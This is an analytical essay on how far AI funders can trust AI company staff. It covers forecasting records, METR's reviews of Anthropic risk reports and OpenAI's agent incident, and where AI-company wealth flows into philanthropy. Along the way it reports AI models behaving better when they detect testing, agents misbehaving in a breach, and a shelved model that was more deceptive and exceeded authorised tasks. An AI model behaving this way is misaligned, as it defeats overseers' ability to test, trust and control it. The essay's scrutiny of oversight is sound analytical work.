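The panel has also underestimated the length of software tasks AI can complete. In a survey that began in April 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The evaluator METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. By then, the superforecasters had changed their forecasts more than the experts had, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They now expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. A funder who had ranked the two groups by their old forecasts would have missed this reversal.

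Todd argues that the leaders of AI companies did best of all. He thinks that anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done "pretty well". Todd has some interest in this conclusion, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. But he also lists his own wrong forecasts, most of which were too cautious.

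Leaders' remarks are harder to score than survey answers, because they are often vague and people can choose which ones to remember. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which didn't happen. Dario Amodei suggested in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. That prediction is still open, but Todd says most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on jobs or growth by now.

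*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, is closer to a forecast by company researchers, since Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. The project estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low, at about $38 billion a year for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic had around $65 billion.

People close to the companies have therefore forecast the speed of AI progress well, as Karnofsky's three friends did in 2016. They may know more, or people who already expected fast progress may have been more likely to join AI companies. Either way, a funder who discounted their forecasts as marketing in early 2025 would have been less prepared for 2026.

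### Reasons for disagreement other than pay

Even a large gap between how company researchers and outsiders judge AI risk wouldn't show that pay caused it, because companies attract people with particular beliefs and experts differ in what they have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, in which those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried about catastrophe. Only 21% of the respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resist being switched off.

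Familiarity with the literature on AI risk could make company safety teams look more alarmed than the average professor, regardless of what either group is paid. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. A fair comparison would match company researchers with academics who know the same literature and do similar work. A pretraining engineer and a safety researcher at the same company may disagree more about risk than two safety researchers at different employers.

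LEAP could eventually help, because it surveys the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that repeated surveys may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. If enough panellists moved from universities to AI companies, the institute could check whether their estimates changed afterwards. This check would be imperfect, since new employees also gain access to new evidence.

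Some company researchers have publicly given very high estimates of risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger at Anthropic has said much the same. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, wrote in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By comparison, forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

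These people chose to speak, so nobody can tell from their statements what their colleagues think. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes a post by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, in which he said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible but express fear in private. If he is right, a funder would learn more from an anonymous survey of company staff than from their press interviews.

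### The statement against Anthropic

In November 2026, many academics and independent experts signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic warns of AI that could improve itself and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The statement accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for regulation that suits it, and using its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the campaign and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the day before Anthropic's share offering. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

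Eleven of the first 21 signatories listed are academics, including the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Thomas Dietterich. GiveWell interviewed Dietterich in 2014. Most of the other academics work in fields such as law, physics and economics, so they signed more as prominent citizens than as experts on AI. None of the 21 gives Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as a current employer.

Several signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf is a co-founder of Hugging Face, whose business depends on openly available models. Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds. These interests don't make their criticism wrong, but a funder who gives less weight to the views of Anthropic's employees because they own shares should also ask what Anthropic's critics stand to gain.

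The signatories disagree about how dangerous AI is. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, points out that they include Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leading voice of the movement to speed up AI development. Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks building superintelligence would probably kill everyone, also signed. They can agree that Anthropic's image is misleading because Verdon thinks the company exaggerates the danger, while Soares thinks it is helping to cause it. Their signatures are therefore poor evidence of how much risk independent experts see in AI.

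Anthropic has long answered such criticism by saying that others will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have safety-focused companies among the leaders. This doesn't rebut the charge about its pledges, since in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. But the signatories don't claim that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals, only that it alone presents itself as the safe one. A funder who accepted the whole statement could still find an Anthropic researcher's advice on a probing method as useful as before, though it would have more reason to doubt that researcher's opinion on whether Anthropic keeps its promises.

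## What outsiders found when they checked developers' own risk assessments

Outside reviews of a company's risk assessment test its researchers' judgement more directly than any survey, because the reviewers see the company's evidence and check whether it leads them to the same conclusion. The evaluator METR carried out several such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, mostly at Anthropic. It agreed that the risk was low at the time, but more than once found Anthropic's reasons too weak to show that.

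### How a risk report is made

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing its abilities and test results. In a risk report, which is broader, a developer argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are, and may cover models that only its staff can use.

Anthropic published its first sabotage risk report in October 2025, as practice for later obligations under its safety policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting against people's wishes in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Karnofsky, who had once decided Open Philanthropy's AI grants, was one of the report's four authors. Hubinger, a former fund manager, was one of two colleagues who reviewed it internally.

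METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review, so the result depended partly on the honesty of the staff who supplied the evidence.

The staff who write a risk report use their judgement to decide which dangers to consider, which tests count as evidence and how to read ambiguous results. When the tests stop being informative, they may also ask colleagues what a model can do.

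Anthropic's August 2026 report was 186 pages long and covered the models it had on 15 July. The most capable was "Model 2", which Anthropic used only internally and considered slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses some of the mistakes Anthropic disclosed. In one, the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. In another, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Outsiders could hardly have discovered either mistake, and the admissions make the report harder to dismiss as marketing.

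### Asking staff whether a model could replace a colleague

Anthropic's safety policy used to have a threshold for models that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. Automated tests became less useful for judging this as models neared full marks on them, so the company also asked its staff.

In November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Claude Opus 4.5, most of them among the heaviest internal users of its coding tool. None thought the model could completely replace a junior researcher, but their median estimate of how much it had raised their own productivity was 100%, and the mean was 220%. In February 2026, the company asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better tools, and none said yes.

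Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also used a staff survey as part of its argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and thought the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR disliked how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

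The missing answer matters less than the size of the sample. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, the 95% upper limit on the share of their colleagues who would say yes is:

1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%

With 15 answers, the limit is 18%. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that everyone is wrong in the same direction, and these employees were not a random sample.

METR's more serious objection was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it replaced anyone. A model can double a team's output without being able to do any one person's job, which is roughly what the Opus 4.5 respondents had described. Finding that a model could not replace researchers was therefore little evidence about whether it was accelerating their research.

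METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It ultimately agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, but in the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

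A funder who had called the same employees would probably have got the right answer about replacement. Asking how much faster the employees' team was finishing projects would have told the funder more, though people often get that wrong too.

### How well people judge their own speed

In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took about 20% longer with AI.

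People with no stake in the programmers' work were no better at predicting how much time AI would save. Machine learning experts predicted that AI would reduce the time the work took by 38%, and economists predicted 39%. A funder who distrusted the programmers' own opinions and asked academic experts instead would have gotten a less accurate estimate.

The tools have improved a lot since then, and METR has struggled to repeat the experiment. It started a larger one in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the data were unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the study probably missed the people AI helped most. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at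 once.

METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two AI models with each other instead of comparing AI with no AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot shows that newer models can save people a lot of time on this kind of work, but it tested only one task, with an easily measured result, and did not measure how much faster a whole company is getting.

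The 2025 trial is therefore a poor guide to how much AI helps company researchers today. It is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI speeds up their work when they haven't measured it, even if they use the best models all day.

### What METR could see

How useful an outside check is depends on what the company shows the outsiders and lets them publish. In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risk that AI agents inside the companies could escape human control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies made no important redactions beyond those noted in the report.

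METR's later work at Anthropic varied more. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In November, METR published its assessment of the pace of research at the company.

| METR's check | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
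|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview and a few tests of METR's own | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment section of the August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| Pace of research | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, and redacted most of the key evidence |

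The first of these was closer to a review of Anthropic's evidence than to an independent test. METR had ten working days of access to the model but relied mainly on what the company told it. METR (2026) assessed the next model, Mythos 5.2, on similar terms and referred readers to its November assessment for a fuller picture. A funder who saw "independent evaluation" in a system card could easily have assumed that METR relied less on the company than it did.

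### Low risk, for other reasons

In the August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The version they read included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these made Anthropic's monitoring of its models look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

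Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had raised a related problem in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. METR's main disagreement with the report was that this awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is weaker support for the company's methods than it seems. If the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, almost any assessment method would have produced the right answer, including one that would miss a dangerous model next year.

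The reason for the low risk matters more to a funder than the estimate. Outside research on monitoring would be less urgent if safeguards kept the risk low, but it is needed soon if the models' limited abilities did, because that protection will disappear as models improve. An Anthropic employee who told a funder only that current risk was low would have been right, as far as METR could tell, but the funder might have drawn the wrong conclusion about grants.

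Some staff would have given the fuller answer. Hubinger said publicly in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But outsiders could not have learned from public documents that the monitoring was weaker than it looked, and an employee might not have been allowed to describe the examples that showed this.

### Research at about twice the old pace

METR's November assessment went much deeper. Its staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, employee surveys, and figures on staffing and the computing power used in training. The company could decline requests, and METR neither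 asked for nor got direct access to the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Their main public evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

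That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later rise look steeper than it was. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the finding may not apply to messier work.

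METR's conclusion also rests on evidence that nobody else can check. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but could not reveal the redacted text. It warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

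It is less clear how much a funder could have learned from Anthropic's staff without METR. One researcher told METR that people now tried far more ideas because AI had cut out the day or two each used to take to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration. The staff had no consensus, so a funder who called only one employee could have heard either explanation. METR itself guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and a smaller share in late 2025.

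### Twelve times faster at their desks

Anthropic employees said in informal polls on the company's internal Slack in October that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to vote. The 2025 trial may lead readers to dismiss such a number.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks it may be about right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she explains why researchers must work much more than twice as fast for a company's models to improve twice as fast.

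Models improve partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to more than double to double the overall pace. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, their contribution must triple, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If they normally supply two thirds, it must rise to 2.5 times its usual rate. Since AI may not explain the whole acceleration, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

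Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, in a standard economic model:

progress on algorithms = √(labour × computing for experiments)

If computing power grows no faster than before, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months researchers need even more help to keep up the pace. This brings her estimate to about ten times, close to what the employees reported.

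The match is encouraging, but the calculation depends heavily on using a square root. If labour counted for more than computing, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a speed-up of three to five times would be enough before allowing for harder ideas. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain. At most, a funder could reasonably conclude that these employees were no longer obviously fooling themselves, and that their figure of 12 times was compatible with METR's figure of two.

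Independent experts had underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, asks why anyone was surprised, when people at the companies had been saying openly that their secret information pointed to rapid progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) On this question, a funder who believed the companies' staff would have done better than one who followed the best-informed outsiders.

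### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. It therefore mattered a good deal whether the true figure was just under or just over two.

Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought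 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Anthropic's own position changed within days:

| 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
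|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Not yet a factor of two |
| August | Private risk report | Probably just under two, plausibly over |
| Early November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review | The July models had plausibly crossed it |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, but that is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it, based on expected future models |

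Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two positions are compatible, because the system card judges only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus also takes into account the progress Anthropic expects. The August wording is also hard to call false, since the uncertainty in these estimates is many times larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. But the public version left out a doubt that Anthropic's staff had written down, and the omission made the company look further from its own threshold.

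In this case, employees knew more than was in the public document. Someone who had read the private report could have told a funder in August to plan for a doubling, if confidentiality allowed even that. The public had to wait until November, a long delay for a funder deciding how quickly to spend.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research's task at OpenAI was to find out what the company's agents had done and why, rather than to check a finished report.

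Two METR employees, Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, went to OpenAI's offices with Greenblatt, a contractor METR had hired for the job. They had planned one two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August, after they questioned how it had compiled the data, and for two more in mid-August, after they pointed out that the data were incomplete. On that last visit, they got a fuller set of records. Their account is in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

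The investigators ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 complete records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much to read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of its own systems, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI wrote a separate report, which METR did not see before publication.

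OpenAI also had a good deal of control over what METR published. It had agreed in advance that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version. METR also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR said that OpenAI had not removed anything else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

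METR acknowledged that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. They stood by their substantive conclusions, but funders should bear in mind that an investigator who needs to be invited back has an interest in the company's goodwill, even without a salary or shares.

One critic thought OpenAI had received too much credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and wanted neutral investigators to have the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a crash. According to The Decoder, METR has since also asked for future investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and suggested that companies run experiments with part of that data removed to help show what caused the behaviour.

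OpenAI's staff could have told a funder some things that METR couldn't, such as what happened in the earlier training incidents. But their understanding was still changing in August, and the first data they gave METR were incomplete. The visits probably improved what OpenAI knew, since its report drew on METR's work. A funder who relied on an employee's account in late July would have heard an early version of events from someone whose company was under heavy criticism.

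### The model OpenAI held back

The best evidence for trusting developers' staff came a month later. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said it fell short of OpenAI's standards for alignment. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

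In this case, the company's own employees found the problem, and their leaders accepted a delay in a very competitive market. No outside evaluator had to pressure them. If staff always reached the conclusions that suited their employer, the model would probably have passed.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be careful, because after the attack on Hugging Face, another badly behaved model could have driven away customers and led to regulation. The public hears when a model fails, but not how close other models came to failing or whether anyone lowered a standard to let one through. One shelved release shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a model, but not how often they miss a problem.

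Before the news came out, a funder could have learned little about GPT-6.1 Astra from OpenAI's staff, who would have had to keep the test results confidential. Afterwards, staff could have been very useful to a funder planning grants on deception. Even if they still couldn't share the results, they could have said in general terms which kinds of tests had caught the problem, which had missed it, and what they wanted someone outside the company to build.

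## Funders whose money comes from AI companies

A funder whose money is in Anthropic shares may want the same answers as an adviser who works at Anthropic, in which case neither has a reason to correct the other. Most remedies for biased advice don't account for this because they assume that the funder is neutral.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a funder who shares the adviser's bias can make more accurate decisions than a neutral one. Suppose the adviser and the funder would both like the estimate of a risk to be 0.1 too low. The adviser can then reveal the exact risk, and the funder acts as if it were 0.1 lower. The squared error is 0.01, compared with 0.031 for a neutral funder, to whom the same adviser would say only "low" or "high". The neutral funder does better only if the bias is above about 0.29, because 0.29² is roughly the squared error of a funder who asks nobody.

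The model covers only a single estimate, though. Over many grants, a neutral funder can notice that an adviser leans one way and look for another adviser, but a funder who leans the same way has no wish to do so.

### Who owns the money and who controls it

Coefficient's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, invested early in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told The New York Times the couple moved this stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise. Because the nonprofit is unnamed, outsiders can't tell whether it is connected to Good Ventures or funds AI safety work.

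Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in May 2021 and attends its board meetings as an observer, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article on the money behind AI safety groups. He also invested early in DeepMind. He leaves most decisions about his grants to recommenders, but the amount he can give may depend partly on Anthropic's success.

Much larger sums are on the way:

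| Source | Approximate value | Who decides how to spend it | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion, at OpenAI's May 2026 valuation | The foundation's board | At least $1 billion planned for 2026 |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion, at the offering price of $83 a share | Each of the seven founders | Up to a year after the listing, and not binding |
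| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion, at $83 | Anthropic | No timetable yet |
| Anthropic employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $66 billion, at $83 | Each employee | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| AI Safety Fund | Just over $10 million in total | Frontier Model Forum | Already making grants |

The Anthropic founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity is the least certain of these sources of funding. Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the founders have not settled who will get the money or when. Two of the founders, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, were among the four people who advised Open Philanthropy on its first AI grants. If the founders' holdings are equal, each has promised about $16 billion, roughly twice what Open Philanthropy has directed to all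 its causes since 2014, so Amodei and Olah could each become a much bigger funder than the foundation they advised.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share given by a longer-serving employee, and one for every share given by a newer one. TechCrunch estimated, as Canelakes reports, that employees had pledged about $23 billion at $95 a share, and that the match would add $53 billion. When the company showed the expense to prospective investors, Weinberg pointed out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that other shareholders bear part of the cost of Anthropic's charitable promises. The match also gives longer-serving employees more influence, because a $1 million gift from one of them becomes $4 million, rather than the $2 million it would become from a newer colleague.

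Anthropic gave the Public Benefit Fund 5% of its shares and set it up as a wholly owned company, not a charity, so that it could switch between kinds of giving. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large gifts to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers who lose out to AI. It rules out spending the shares on lobbying or political donations. Anthropic also says there that it keeps its safety research in-house because the work has commercial value, so outside safety groups may get little from the fund.

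Anthropic's board ultimately controls the fund. A special share gives the founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, and its trustees appoint their own successors. The founders therefore can't direct the fund alone, and no outside charity or public body has a vote on it.

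The OpenAI Foundation has the closest tie to a single company. It owns 26% of OpenAI and controls it, so it has to supervise the company whose success pays for its grants. The foundation gave away $7.5 million in the year before OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, according to Mentat's *A $130B nonprofit that gave away $7.5M*. It has since promised $25 billion in the long run, but its planned giving for 2026 is less than half a percent of the value of its stake.

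An ordinary private foundation in the US has to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, which would be $11 billion in this case. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity and has no such minimum. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public conversation from July 2026, Berger said he expected it to become a private foundation eventually. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replied that it could legally meet its $1 billion target by moving the money into a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor can give to charities later. Berger doubted that it would do so. (Asterisk, the magazine that hosted them, receives money from Coefficient.)

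The AI Safety Fund is far smaller, but its money came from both developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and philanthropists (Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation). The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, managed the fund from late 2023 until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum then took over. Its founding members are the same four companies, so an industry body now manages money meant partly for independent evaluation of its members' models.

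Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that together received more than $5 million. One is for Apollo Research, an evaluator, to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming against their users. Several others deal with biological and computer security, where the companies and the public want much the same thing. Judging by their titles, none of the projects appears to study how the companies themselves behave. The fund had published its calls for proposals months before its change of manager, so that change can't explain the absence.

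### Ransohoff's projection

Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known estimate of how much AI money will reach charity. In Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, she adds up three sources:

- **OpenAI Foundation:** $850 billion × 26% ≈ $220 billion
- **Anthropic's founders:** $900 billion × 13% × 80% ≈ $90 billion
- **Anthropic's employees:** about $60 billion

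The total is $370 billion. If the owners give away 10% of it annually, they would give $37 billion a year. She considers 10% fairly cautious, because foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%.

Anthropic's listing allows an updated estimate. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, the founders' pledge of $112 billion implies that they own about 9% of Anthropic, not 13%. But the company's value has risen by two thirds since May, so the total for the same three sources is slightly higher, at $398 billion. Adding the Public Benefit Fund, which didn't exist in May, brings the total to about $469 billion, or $47 billion a year.

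The three Anthropic sources together amount to about 3 billion shares, which gives a simple formula:

annual giving = payout rate × (value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake + 3 billion × Anthropic's share price)

Each $1 increase in Anthropic's share price adds about $300 million a year to projected giving, more than the OpenAI Foundation was expected to spend on AI safety in 2026.

| Anthropic share price | OpenAI Foundation's stake | Total assets | Given per year at 5% | At 10% | At 15% |
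|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $41.50 | $110 billion | $235 billion | $12 billion | $23 billion | $35 billion |
| $83 | $220 billion | $469 billion | $23 billion | $47 billion | $70 billion |
| $111.50 | $220 billion | $555 billion | $28 billion | $55 billion | $83 billion |
| $166 | $440 billion | $938 billion | $47 billion | $94 billion | $141 billion |

These price changes are plausible. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 on their third day of trading. The fall cut the paper value of the charitable promises by about $72 billion, nearly nine times what Coefficient has given since 2014.

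The value of the Public Benefit Fund is even more sensitive to the share price, because Anthropic's board may give the fund another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offering price of $83 a share, so the next addition could come at about $124.50. The fund would then be worth 2.1 times as much as at $83, because each share would be worth 1.5 times as much and the fund's stake would have grown from 5% to 7%. Anthropic has not announced any rule for taking shares back if the price falls.

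The payout rate is at least as uncertain as the price. Reich said that in earlier waves of new wealth, giving rates even among the wealthy stayed at around 1% to 1.5% a year, despite very public efforts to encourage philanthropy. At 1.5%, today's assets would produce $7 billion a year in donations. His rate and Ransohoff's may not be directly comparable, since hers applies only to money already set aside for charity. Reich also said giving could be faster this time, because people who think AI will bring abundance within ten or 20 years have little reason to save their donations for later.

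Nobody knows what share will go to AI safety. The seven largest AI safety funders expected to give a combined $1.8 billion or so in 2026, so the new donors could double that by giving about 4% of $47 billion.

### What a fall in AI shares would do

TNW argues that if AI shares fall, the budget for examining AI companies will shrink just as the need for it grows. Ransohoff's arithmetic implies that the budget would shrink if funders paid out a fixed share of their assets, but today's main funders don't. If the OpenAI Foundation's stake lost 80% of its value, its planned $1 billion would still be only 2.3% of what remained. Coefficient's money comes overwhelmingly from Facebook, which protects it only partly because Facebook's parent company, Meta, also builds AI models and its shares could fall along with the others.

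Anthropic's employees and founders are more exposed, at least for now. Donors who sell their shares and put the money into ordinary investments no longer depend on the company. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027. If the shares crash before then, the money they have to donate will fall by the full loss in the shares' value.

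AI safety groups lost roughly $32 million a year in grants when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Fraud caused the collapse, but it left grantees having to replace a donor whose wealth was mostly in one company, as they might after a fall in AI shares.

A crash could also hurt groups that receive no money from AI companies. Berger told Reich that Coefficient was trying to spend faster, partly to cover the period until much more money arrives and partly to build organisations that can use it. If the new donors never come, Coefficient will have expanded groups that it can't support alone, and their budgets could shrink even if Coefficient hasn't lost any of its own money.

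The need for outside scrutiny might not grow at the same time. If shares fell because AI progress had stalled, evaluators would have less to worry about. But if shares fell after a serious accident, or because companies were desperate for revenue and cutting corners, the need would grow and TNW's warning would be right.

### Whether employees would fund their employer's critics

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises an argument that rich employees of an AI company, each giving sincerely, could together leave the company's critics with little money without meaning to. People who work together hear the same news, have the same friends and consult the same advisers about giving. They will tend to like evaluations and alignment research that their company can use, and few will think of paying for a campaign to stop the company.

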